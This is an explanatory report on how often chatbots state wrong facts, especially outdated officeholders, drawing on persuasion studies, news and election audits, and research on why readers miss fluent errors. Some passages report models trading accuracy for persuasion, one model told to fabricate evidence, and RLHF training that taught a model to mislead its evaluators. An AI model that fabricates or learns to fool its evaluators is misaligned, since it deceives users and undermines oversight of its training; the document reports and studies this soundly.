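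Training chatbots to be more persuasive also made them less accurate. The researchers built a second model to predict which of several possible replies would be most persuasive, and had the chatbot send that one. In two open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

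Hackenburg and colleagues also looked for the most persuasive combination of model, strategy and training. Conversations using that combination averaged 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, across the conditions they tested. The 16% is lower than the overall figure of 19%, perhaps because averaging by conversation gives less weight to long conversations with many errors.

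Accuracy and persuasion do not always trade off against each other. When the researchers trained the open models to imitate successful conversations, the share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 points and persuasion hardly changed. The experiments also gave no sign that false claims persuade people better than true ones. When the researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to make up evidence whenever that would help, its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 points and it became no more persuasive. Across the experiments, conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. The trade-off probably occurs because a chatbot pushed to supply many facts gets more of them wrong.

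Larger models weren't always more accurate. Among open models the researchers trained in the same way, ten times as much computing power went with about five more accurate claims per hundred. The researchers found no clear relationship among commercial models. In one experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about 13 percentage points more than for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released over two years earlier.

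### Accuracy when a chatbot supports a candidate

A second study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, tested chatbots that argued for particular candidates around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. It also included an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. A search-enabled Perplexity model scored the accuracy of the chatbots' statements from 0 to 100.

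In all three countries, chatbots were less accurate when they supported the candidate further to the right. The gap was about 3 points in Canada, 6 in Poland and 22.5 in the United States, where the chatbots supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. For the ballot measure, the median score was 90, and the side the chatbot took made no clear difference.

The errors in the American experiment were concentrated at the start of the conversation. The researchers' regression implies average scores of about 88 for the first pro-Harris message and 53 for the first pro-Trump message, rising to about 92 and 83 by the fourth message. This is direct evidence against treating errors as independent, because a reader's chance of seeing one depended heavily on the candidate and on how early the message came.

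Lin and colleagues had 12 other models write opening replies to 400 of the participants to test whether the gap was specific to one system. Every model was less accurate when supporting Trump, and the average gap was almost 49 points. The most accurate model, Qwen2.5-72B, averaged 62 out of 100, and the least accurate, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 38. These models were available by early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about the leading systems of late 2026.

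In the study by Lin and colleagues, telling chatbots to avoid facts and evidence didn't make them more accurate. Chatbots given this instruction scored 4.7 points lower than the others in Canada, and there was no clear difference in Poland. The study scored whole messages, so a vague or slanted argument could lose points even if it contained few checkable facts. Hackenburg and colleagues counted something different, which may be why their result seems to conflict with this one.

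The published examples show that the score covered more than false statements of fact. One message said that Harris supported Medicare for All, a proposal for universal public health insurance. It received 25 out of 100 because the answer was superseded: Harris had dropped the policy by 2024. Another message suggested that Trump's focus on growth could lead to policies that helped businesses develop cleaner technology. It received 20 because his record suggested the opposite, although the sentence was a prediction. A third received 25 largely for giving Trump too much credit for economic growth. An average score of 70 therefore doesn't mean that 30% of the claims were false.

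### How far to trust the checking software

Both studies used language models to do the checking, because people could not have checked almost half a million claims. Hackenburg and colleagues tested their method by giving 198 GPT-4o messages to two professional fact-checkers. The software's accuracy scores correlated at 0.84 with the average of the fact-checkers' scores. The fact-checkers agreed less closely with each other, at 0.67, which shows how much judgment the task involves.

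That is good evidence that the software could distinguish more accurate messages from less accurate ones, but weaker evidence for the 19% figure. A checker that scored every claim 15 points too low would still correlate perfectly with the correct scores, but it would push many claims below the cutoff of 50. The test also covered only one of the 19 models.

Lin and colleagues compared a Perplexity model's ratings of 207 online articles with those of three professional fact-checkers. The model's ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with the fact-checkers', higher than the 0.62 among the fact-checkers. Where all three people agreed, the model nearly always ranked true articles above the others, but it did less well on the 93 articles that divided them. Lin and colleagues also showed 80 chatbot statements with the model's evaluations to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans, whose average rating favored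 the evaluation in every case. This makes partisan bias in the checker a less likely explanation for the gap between Harris and Trump. However, the participants judged evaluations that the model had already explained to them, and it is easier to accept an explained evaluation than to reach it independently.

A team from Stanford and other institutions asked 15 models to predict which of six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", the fact-checking site PolitiFact had given to more than 6,000 political claims. The models struggled unless the researchers supplied curated evidence, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. Choosing among six labels is harder than sorting claims into accurate and inaccurate, so this result doesn't contradict the two persuasion studies, but it does suggest that the borderline cases in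 those studies are unreliable.

A checker may also make the same errors as the model it checks. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, one version of GPT-4o checked claims written by other versions. Web search reduces this risk, but the checker and the model may still find the same wrong page.

Claim extraction may be the weakest step for detecting errors about officeholders. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to leave out statements that were very obvious or extremely common knowledge, and not to mention that its training data ended in October 2023. At that time the prime minister was Rishi Sunak, Keir Starmer's predecessor. If a chatbot wrote in 2025 that Sunak was the current prime minister, GPT-4o could have treated this as common knowledge and left it out, so the claim would never have reached the checker. It is unknown whether this happened, but the procedure could miss errors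 caused by a change of government.

### What this implies for wrong officeholders

None of these benchmarks or studies counts wrong officeholders separately. SimpleQA and the closed-book part of FACTS exclude questions whose answers change over time, and AA-Omniscience has no separate category for politics. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to remove polling topics that directly mentioned individual people, so most of their conversations were about policies such as hospital funding or housing. Lin and colleagues' chatbots discussed named candidates, but each message received a single score, which doesn't show whether a name, a statistic or an interpretation was wrong.

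The overall error rates don't show how often models name the wrong officeholder. Suppose 2% of the claims in Hackenburg and colleagues' study named an officeholder. The study's overall error rate could be 19% whether all of those names were right or all were wrong, because wrong names would contribute at most 2 percentage points.

The rate is probably much lower than 19% for well-known national leaders who have held office for some time. Their names appear very often in training text, whereas the most persuasive strategy involved asking for statistics, studies and little-known facts, which are easier to get wrong. The rate could be higher for junior ministers and recent appointments, and AA-Omniscience suggests that the choice of model matters most in those cases. When a model without web search can't correctly name the fisheries minister, it will usually give a wrong answer if it behaves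 like Claude Fable 5.1 on that test, but usually won't if it behaves like Gemini 4 Carbon.

Hossain and colleagues' handover tests come closer to measuring the problem, but they used small base models, not chatbots. Audits of news and voting answers test real products, though they mix questions about officeholders with questions on other subjects.

To measure the error rate directly, a tester would ask about one office at a time, on a stated date, and count correct, outdated, otherwise wrong and missing answers separately. If the true error rate were 2%, the tester would need roughly 750 randomly chosen offices to estimate it to within one percentage point, and several times that number to compare presidents with deputy ministers.

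## How often chatbots are wrong about news and elections

Broadcasters, newspapers and election groups have tested the chatbots that people use, mostly with web search available. The failure rates they published range from about 5% to 90% of answers. The chatbots differ in accuracy, but much of that range comes from differences in what the testers asked and what they counted as a failure.

### The broadcasters' study

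The EBU and the BBC published the best-documented test of chatbots' news answers in October 2025, and many of the wrong officeholders described earlier come from it. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 core questions. Finland's Yle asked them in both Finnish and Swedish, so there were 23 sets of answers. The EBU had 2,709 answers after excluding refusals, failed attempts and answers that nobody was available to review.

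The questions came from real searches by the broadcasters' audiences, such as "Why did Justin Trudeau resign?" and "Who is the Pope?" The organizers favored topics that most of the broadcasters had covered, and did not consider difficulty. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks for the test. Each prompt began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, which few readers would do. This request may have helped the assistants by pointing them to a reliable outlet, or hurt them by steering them away from a better page, but measuring its effect would require answers to the same questions without it.

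The raters were 271 journalists from the participating broadcasters. They did not know which assistant had written each answer. They could rate an answer's accuracy as "no issues", "some issues" (minor inaccuracies that would not materially mislead a reader), "significant issues" (inaccuracies that could materially mislead a reader) or "don't know". They judged each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it.

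### What the 45% includes

The study's best-known result is that 45% of answers had at least one significant problem. The headline of the EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), presents this figure as how often assistants misrepresent the news. But it also covers poor sourcing, which affected 31% of answers, and missing context, which affected 14%. An answer that names the right pope could count toward the 45% because it has no links. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, so more than half of the answers in the 45% had no significant accuracy problem.

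The 20% figure still combines errors of fact with inaccurate quotations, but the counts in the report's appendix separate the two. Journalists found significant factual errors in 464 of the 2,709 answers (17%) and minor ones in another 840 (31%), so about 48% of answers contained a factual error. They rated 1,364 answers, about half, as completely accurate and could not judge the remaining 41.

The percentages in the last two columns below come from those counts and leave out misquotations.

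| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem | Significant factual error | Any factual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 51% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 45% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 50% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 46% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 17% | 48% |

Gemini was by far the worst assistant on the headline measure, but it had the fewest significant factual errors. It did worse on quotations, which had significant problems in 20% of the answers that included them. Without Gemini, the headline figure would have been about 34%.

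Gemini often named a broadcaster as its source without linking to the broadcaster's page. The EBU suggests that it may have done this because of the opening request for the broadcaster's sources. If so, the wording of the test caused some of the problems counted in the 45%, and ordinary users would see fewer of them.

The share of answers with significant accuracy problems also varied greatly between broadcasters, from 8% to 40%. Each broadcaster had only about 120 answers per language, so some variation would be expected by chance. But if the true rate had been 20% everywhere, most broadcasters would have fallen between about 13% and 27%, so chance alone doesn't explain the spread. Assistants may be worse in some languages, or some websites may be harder to search, but the EBU also expects that some newsrooms marked more strictly than others. The data don't show how much each of these contributed,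 so they don't support a ranking of countries.

### Whether the assistants improved

The BBC had run a smaller test of the same four assistants in December 2024. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% in that test to 25% six months later. Gemini's rate fell from 46% to 25% and Copilot's also improved, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve.

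The overall drop could be due to sampling error. With only 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 13 percentage points to a rise of one. The share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, a drop too large to be explained by sampling error alone.

The two rounds also differed in ways that could bias the comparison in either direction. The BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free ones in the second, which may hide some progress. But coordinating 22 broadcasters meant setting the questions further in advance, so the second round was less likely to include developing stories. Assistants struggle with such stories, so having fewer of them would make the second-round results look better.

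Assistants refused 3% of questions in the first BBC round but only 0.5% of the 3,113 questions in the international study, a change that involves no judgment by raters. The drop matters because refusing to answer is the simplest way to avoid naming the wrong person.

In October 2025, the EBU said it was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis, but it does not seem to have published another round by early December 2026. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), a July report on an EBU event in Geneva, still cites the 2025 results. During the test, ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the 20% figure applies to products that are now several generations old.

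### Voter guides for every county

The Washington Post's October 2026 test is far more recent and covers a narrower task. Schaul and Duncan collected more than 3,000 voter guides from six chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Perplexity, Google's AI Mode and Amazon's Alexa+. They checked which congressional district each guide gave for the address. Each address has one correct district, so the result depends much less on a rater's opinion than the EBU's does.

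The guides named no district 48% of the time. Of those that did name one, 22% named the wrong one. The share of all guides with a wrong district is therefore

(1 − 0.48) × 0.22 ≈ 0.11.

Out of every 100 guides, 48 had no district, about 41 had the right one and about 11 had the wrong one.

Some coverage counted missing districts as errors. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the test under the line "A nearly 48-percent error rate", although it goes on to explain that the chatbots had failed to find a district. Leaving out the district is still a failure, because every voter had a House race on the ballot and a guide without it is incomplete. But a wrong district is more misleading, because it shows voters candidates they can't vote for, whereas an omission leaves them to look up the race themselves.

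The chatbots rank quite differently by errors than by completeness. Claude and Alexa+ made the most errors, naming the wrong district for more than one address in five. ChatGPT, AI Mode and Perplexity made the fewest because they usually named no district. If the reporters divided the guides evenly among the six chatbots, Claude and Alexa+ together produced more than half of the wrong districts.

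The 11% is also a rate per guide, not per voter. The Post used addresses in each of the country's roughly 3,100 counties, so Loving County, Texas, which had 64 residents at the 2020 census, counts as much in such a sample as Los Angeles County, which had ten million. A small county usually lies within one congressional district, while a large city can contain several, so the rate for a typical voter could well be higher.

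The 11% covers only guides with the wrong district. A guide with the right district could still list wrong candidates or a Senate race that didn't exist, and the Post published no rate for either error. The share of guides with at least one error was therefore at least 11%, and probably higher.

### Questions about how to vote

Testers have been asking chatbots about voting rules since before the 2024 US presidential election. AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information* (2024) describes a workshop at which more than 40 election officials and AI experts put 26 questions to five models and rated the 130 answers for accuracy, bias, completeness and harm. The organizers said the sample was small and did not claim it was representative, and none of the five models is current. The workshop is now useful mainly as a template, since later studies ask many of the same questions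 on a much larger scale.

The largest of these comes from Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG, 2026), a US nonprofit, which published interim results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. By then, its contractor, Dewey Digital, had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close House, Senate and governors' races. The answers came from ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features, AI Mode and AI Overviews. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, on subjects from candidates' backgrounds to likely winners.

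In a sample from October 2026, 13.9% of answers to questions about voting logistics stated something inaccurate or outdated. IFPG judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) repeats an NPR report that Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. A deadline that is too early does less harm, which is one reason the 5.9% figure is so much lower than the 13.9%.

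The rates come from the October sample, not from all 151,872 answers, so the large total is a poor guide to their precision. Across all questions, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error, and 10.9% contained either a clear error or a misleading claim. The rates also depend heavily on the subject. Answers about voting logistics consist largely of dates and requirements that a checker can mark wrong, while answers about a candidate's record leave more room for vague statements that are hard to fault.

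Differences between chatbots were larger still. About a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were inaccurate or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If all seven products supplied equal numbers of answers, the other four must have averaged about 7%. A voter who uses Claude therefore faces a much higher risk of error than the 13.9% average suggests, while users of most of the other products face a lower one.

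Anthropic disputed the result, saying that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, NPR). The objection is reasonable in principle, because that interface doesn't receive Anthropic's system-prompt updates. But IFPG said it had obtained comparable results on Claude's website, and Claude was also among the two worst chatbots in the Post's test. Results from the developer interface also matter to anyone who uses a voter tool that another company has built on Claude.

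In a June 2026 test, De la Fuente and colleagues collected 2,400 answers in English and Spanish, an average of 400 per model, and assessed their accuracy and sourcing. They published the results in September. Muse Spark gave the wrong date for Election Day twice, or in about 0.5% of its answers. That figure covers only one kind of error in one model, and many of the questions did not call for the election date.

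Comparing error rates between languages can be misleading because a chatbot may answer less often in one of them. In IFPG's test, 32% of voting questions asked in Spanish ended in a refusal, a technical error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. If a chatbot with those response rates got 10% of its completed answers wrong in both languages, its error rate across all questions would be 8.6% in English and 6.8% in Spanish. It would look more reliable in Spanish only because it answered fewer questions.

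States United measured whether ChatGPT and Google AI directed voters to official information. It collected 497 answers in six states in September and October 2025, and 402 in three states the following January and February. To test whether personalization changed the results, it collected some of the second-round Google answers from an account with a history of browsing pages skeptical of elections. The organization found the later answers more accurate but still often incomplete and poorly sourced. Its best-known figure, that the tools led voters to authoritative information less than half the time, is not an error rate, because an answer with the correct deadline fails if it lacks an official link, and one with the wrong deadline can pass if it includes one.

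### The experts' 90%

In May 2026, the evaluation company Forum AI published the highest failure rate of all. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Of the answers about elections, 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and nearly 36% contained at least one factual error.

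The remaining answers, at least 54% of the total, failed only because of bias or poor sources. Those may be serious faults, but experts can disagree about them in a way they can't about who won an election. Anchor Change's *voters are using ai to fact check*, a newsletter by one of Forum AI's experts, nevertheless says chatbots are getting facts wrong "nearly every time". It also says the experts judged more than 12,500 responses, which matches about 3,100 questions to each of four chatbots. That total covers every topic, including health care and foreign affairs, so the election figures are based on fewer answers.

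Forum AI's 36% covers any factual error, while the EBU's 20% covers only errors serious enough to mislead. The comparable EBU figure is 48%. The difference between 48% and 36% doesn't show that chatbots improved between 2025 and 2026, because the questions, products and raters also changed.

### Repeated questions and false premises

Most audits test a chatbot on each question only once. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, Full Fact asked chatbots the same questions every day. As the title indicates, a chatbot can answer a question wrongly one day and correctly the next.

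The consequences are easiest to see with an example. Suppose a chatbot names the former health minister, Tomas Hale, in 20% of its answers and the current one, Ines Varga, in the rest. A tester who asks once has an 80% chance of seeing the right name and concluding that the chatbot knows it. Someone who asks every day for a week has a chance of

1 − 0.8⁷ ≈ 0.79

of seeing Hale at least once. But a report that the chatbot "got it wrong during the week" would make a 20% error rate sound much worse. Repeated tests should therefore give the share of all answers that were wrong. A single run of many different questions can still produce a fair average, as long as nobody uses it to declare that a chatbot knows or doesn't know a particular fact.

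Other testers build a falsehood into the question. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, checks how often chatbots repeat false claims circulating online. The Next Web reports that the rate rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later. Over the same period, the share of prompts that the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, according to figures the EBU quotes.

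Much of the apparent deterioration comes from the chatbots answering more often. In 2024 they repeated the false claim in 18 out of every 69 prompts they answered, or 26%. If that rate had stayed the same while refusals disappeared, the overall figure would have risen from 18% to 26% without the answers getting any worse. The further rise to 35% may mean that the answers did get worse, or that the chatbots used to decline the harder questions.

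Chatbots did surprisingly well in a newer test. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes 30 questions that NPR and NewsGuard based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia between December 2025 and July 2026. Some of the AI summaries above search results called for more caution. The chatbots' good results don't conflict with the poor results on voter guides, because a chatbot can often find a published rebuttal of a well-known propaganda story, but not an article explaining that a particular Maryland address is outside the 5th District.

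### Why the figures differ

The same voter guide could raise or lower a chatbot's score depending on who tested it. If a chatbot placed a voter in the right congressional district and listed the right candidates, but gave a registration deadline two days late and no official link, the Post would mark the guide correct in its district count. IFPG would count the deadline as an error that could mislead a voter, and Forum AI would record an answer with a factual error. States United would count the missing link as a failure but not the late deadline. EBU raters would probably have found significant problems with both accuracy and sourcing.

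Answer length matters too, because nearly all these rates are per answer. If an election answer contained 20 independent factual claims, a 36% error rate per answer would mean that only about 2.2% of claims were wrong. Clustered errors would raise that share, but it could still be far below 36%. It is therefore misleading to compare the audits' rates with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that 19% of claims in persuasive conversations were inaccurate.

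The choice of questions has a similar effect within a single study. The EBU's raters found significant problems other than sourcing in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, but in 47% of those about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake. The study's 2,709 answers come from only 30 questions, so a different 30 could have produced a noticeably different average, regardless of how many broadcasters asked them.

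None of the question sets is a random sample of what people ask chatbots. The EBU and IFPG based their questions on searches, which people word differently from a conversation, and the Post asked for a complete voter guide. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that most people who asked Claude about the elections wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. They were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in judicial races and ballot measures. The audits' main figures cover House districts, closely fought races and voting rules, so they provide little evidence about accuracy in the obscure contests where voters may rely on chatbots most. Those contests also get less press coverage, so the model and its search tool have less information to draw on.

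Raters are another source of error. Hackenburg and colleagues' two professional fact-checkers agreed only moderately on the accuracy of chatbot messages, and the gap between the EBU's broadcasters suggests that newsrooms also apply different standards. A rater can miss a wrong name for the same reason a reader can. The EBU's project teams rechecked every problem that a journalist had marked as significant, which would catch false alarms but would not catch a former minister whom the journalist had accepted as the current one.

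Many of the testers also have a stake in the result. The broadcasters say that AI assistants take readers away from their websites, and they want regulators to act. The Post's article discloses that the newspaper has partnerships with OpenAI and Perplexity and that Amazon's executive chairman owns it. These interests don't make the findings wrong, and district numbers are easy to check, but judgments of bias, context or tone call for more caution. AI companies also have a stake in their own figures, which often measure something more flattering, such as how often a model searches the web.

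The products in each audit may change within days. OpenAI, like Amazon, appeared to alter how its chatbot handled voter guides after the Post contacted it. Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* for continuous checks so that policymakers and the public can see how AI systems affect politics. Repeating a fixed set of questions would also show whether a lower error rate reflects a better chatbot or an easier test. The answers to questions about officeholders would need updating after every election, but that would take little work compared with rating thousands of chatbot answers from scratch.

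### How many of the errors are wrong names

None of these audits publishes a separate error rate for names. The EBU's question "Who is the Pope?" comes closest to testing this, as the only one of its published core questions that asks directly who holds an office. The EBU doesn't give the result for that question, but it lists the six core questions with the highest rates of significant problems, excluding sourcing, and the six with the lowest. The question about the pope is on neither list, so its rate of such problems must lie between 18% and 38%.

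That range includes answers with too little context as well as wrong names. With four assistants and 23 sets of answers, there were at most 92 answers to the question. At least three, the published ones from ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, named Francis. If raters always treated the wrong pope as a significant error, between 3% and 38% of the answers named the wrong man. This second range is too wide to be a very useful estimate, and it applies to a question asked two to five weeks after a change of officeholder, when outdated answers are especially likely.

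The Post's district count is a more useful substitute. A chatbot that puts an address in the wrong district will usually name the wrong representative or candidates, so the 11% roughly indicates how often a voter guide points to the wrong House race. It doesn't measure how often a chatbot gets the names wrong once it has the right district, or how often it wrongly answers questions that require no address, such as "Who represents Maryland's 5th District?"

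The BBC tested names more directly before the 2026 Welsh election, when it asked several chatbots to list the candidates in particular places. *AI chatbots giving misleading voting advice in run-up to election* reports that ChatGPT and Meta AI gave names that did not match the real lists. Gemini's suggestions included a former member who had died and a candidate running elsewhere. The BBC gave examples but no error rate, although candidate lists would be easy to score because officials publish the correct names before every election.

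The table brings together the main rates. Dates refer to when the testers collected the answers, except where marked as publication dates.

| Question type and tester | Search access | Date | Unit counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News questions, EBU | Yes | May–June 2025 | Answers with a significant accuracy problem, including misquotations | 20% |
| News questions, EBU | Yes | May–June 2025 | Answers with any factual error | 48% |
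| BBC news questions, EBU | Yes | December 2024; May–June 2025 | Answers with a significant accuracy problem | 31%; 25% |
| "Who is the Pope?", EBU | Yes | May–June 2025 | Answers with a significant problem other than sourcing | Between 18% and 38% |
| Prompts built on false claims, NewsGuard | Yes | August 2025 | Answers repeating the claim | 35% |
| Election questions, Forum AI | Choice of sources also judged | Published May 2026 | Answers with at least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
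| Voting rules, de la Fuente and colleagues | Sourcing also judged | June 2026 | Muse Spark answers with the wrong Election Day | About 0.5% |
| Voter guides, Schaul and Duncan | Yes | Published October 2026 | All guides, counting those with a wrong district | About 11% |
| Voter guides, Schaul and Duncan | Yes | Published October 2026 | Guides that named a district, counting wrong ones | 22% |
| Voting logistics, IFPG | Yes; Claude partly through its developer interface | October 2026 | Answers wrong or outdated on a stated fact | 13.9% |
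| All election questions, IFPG | Yes; Claude partly through its developer interface | October 2026 | Answers with a clear factual error | 5.1% |

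## Why readers miss errors in fluent text

The journalists and researchers who counted these errors were checking for them, and most could look up the right answer. Someone who asks a chatbot to name the health minister usually doesn't know the answer, so they have to judge the response by what else they know, whether it contradicts itself, how it sounds and which sources it cites.

### What a reader can go on

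Take this summary of a debate in Ines Varga's fictional country:

> On 4 March 2026 parliament began debating the hospital bill. The health minister, Tomas Hale, said it would shorten waiting times for surgery and give regional hospitals control of their own budgets. Opposition parties said the government had not explained how it would pay for the changes. The health committee will examine the bill in April, and members will hold a final vote in June.

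Varga had replaced Hale four months earlier, and she gave the speech. The rest is true.

A reader who knows that Varga is the minister will catch the error at once. A reader who stopped following the news in 2025 is more likely to miss it than one who knows nothing, because they remember Hale as the minister. Knowing about hospitals or parliamentary procedure doesn't help, because the summary is accurate on those subjects.

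The summary doesn't contradict itself either. Copilot's answer about Pope Francis included the date of his death, which revealed the error, but nothing here conflicts with Hale being the minister. The false sentence has the same flat tone as the true ones. Opening a link might settle the matter, but an article from 2024 would identify Hale as the minister. A reader who checked only the date of the final vote would find it correct and might trust the rest.

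Fluent text mostly lacks the signs people say they use to spot errors. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had come across hallucinations. More than half of that group said they recognized them mainly by the poor quality of the content, and 5% mentioned intuition or common sense. These answers cover only the errors people caught. One participant said, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected".

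Errors in ordinary conversations also tend to be plausible. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked 50 chatbot conversations and found 12 responses with factual claims, nine of which had at least one error. Typical errors were numbers that were slightly off and invented book titles credited to real authors. Users did not always notice, and in two cases they preferred the response with the most mistakes. The sample is far too small to estimate an error rate, but it shows how much judging accuracy depends on the reader. An expert on Italian comics kept testing the model until it hallucinated, while another user dismissed correct answers about COVID-19 vaccines as propaganda.

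In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), computer engineering students most often reported catching hallucinations in coding and other technical subjects, which they knew well. Few people know a government's junior ministers that well, so they may not notice when a model names the wrong one.

### Fluency and the feeling of truth

Psychologists use "fluency" to mean how easily a person takes in information. In a 1999 experiment, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colors that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the easily readable statements true more often than chance, although the color had nothing to do with the facts. In a 2020 review of research on truth judgments, Nadia Brashier and Elizabeth Marsh list such feelings of ease as one of three things people rely on, along with how often the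 statements they meet are true and whether a statement fits what they remember.

Readers are more likely to believe the sentence about Hale because it is easy to read, most sentences in chatbot answers are true, and Hale really was the health minister.

People can also miss a wrong name when they know the right one. In 1981, Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson described this effect, now called the Moses illusion. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", even though they know the story is about Noah. The illusion depends on the two figures being similar, and hardly anyone would overlook "Nixon" in the same question. A former minister and the current one are similar in roughly the same way, so even some readers who have heard of Varga may not notice that the text names Hale instead.

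A 2026 study, *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, fits this account. It recorded the electrical brain activity of 27 people as they read model-written text. Responses to hallucinated and correct words differed only when the reader recognized the hallucination. The researchers suggest that fluent, plausible wording dampens the brain's usual reaction to a conflict. A simpler explanation is that some participants didn't know the facts, so they had no conflict to detect.

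Readers can't take extra care with machine-written text unless someone labels it. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news texts and found that people could not distinguish the output of six families of models from human writing. The experiment did not test whether people could find false details.

### Experiments with model output

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judge a model's answers from its explanations. Each of 301 participants in the United States saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

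The first 122 participants saw the models' ordinary explanations. The last two columns below give the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Model and type of question | Correct answers | Score using the model's internal confidence | Score using readers' confidence |
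|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answers | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal probabilities separated the two much better, but the text gave readers little of that information. The questions were harder than everyday ones, because the researchers chose them to cover every level of model confidence, and all three models are now old.

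The other 179 participants saw explanations of different lengths. For the short-answer questions, the typical long version had 95 words and the short one 24. The briefest, at about nine words, gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their score on that task, across all question types, was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest. A paragraph about Hale's career might therefore make a reader more confident that he is the minister without giving any evidence that he still is.

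Distrust alone didn't help much. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A reader who suspects that Hale is the wrong name still needs to find out who replaced him.

An older experiment shows how training can make wrong answers more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) applied reinforcement learning from human feedback to Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023. In this method, developers train a second model to predict which answers people will approve of, then adjust the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly.

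The 35 hired evaluators had experience in reading and question-answering, and many were teachers, writers or editors. For each question, they had three minutes to consult a passage of about 5,000 tokens, read the model's argument for one of two possible answers, and decide which answer was right. Correct decisions earned twice as much as wrong ones.

Evaluators accepted 41.0% of the model's wrong answers before the training and 65.1% afterward, more than they would have accepted by tossing a coin. In a second version, which used feedback from a public website where people compare chatbots, the share rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The model's accuracy hardly changed in either case.

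Before training, the model sometimes began an argument by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its mistakes easy for evaluators to catch. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for being correct instead of for winning approval, it misled people far less often. The percentages don't apply to current chatbots, which are much more capable and go through more varied training. Evaluators might also have done better with more than three minutes.

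Long evaluations can also tire readers. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three evaluators judged answers from four chatbots without knowing which chatbot wrote each one. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features and let well-written wrong answers pass. One prompt concerned an "AI & Democracy Summit" in Brussels in April 2025 that never took place. Gemini described its outcomes and cited credible pages about related topics. The study can illustrate the problem but not measure it, because it had only three evaluators, all from the research team.

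None of these experiments, and apparently no other published test, measured how many readers notice when one officeholder is replaced with another. The short-answer questions used by Steyvers and colleagues included politics as one of seven topics, but their main results combine all seven. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) used text with swapped names and places to test whether models could repair it, and a language model rather than readers rated how hard each swap would be to spot.

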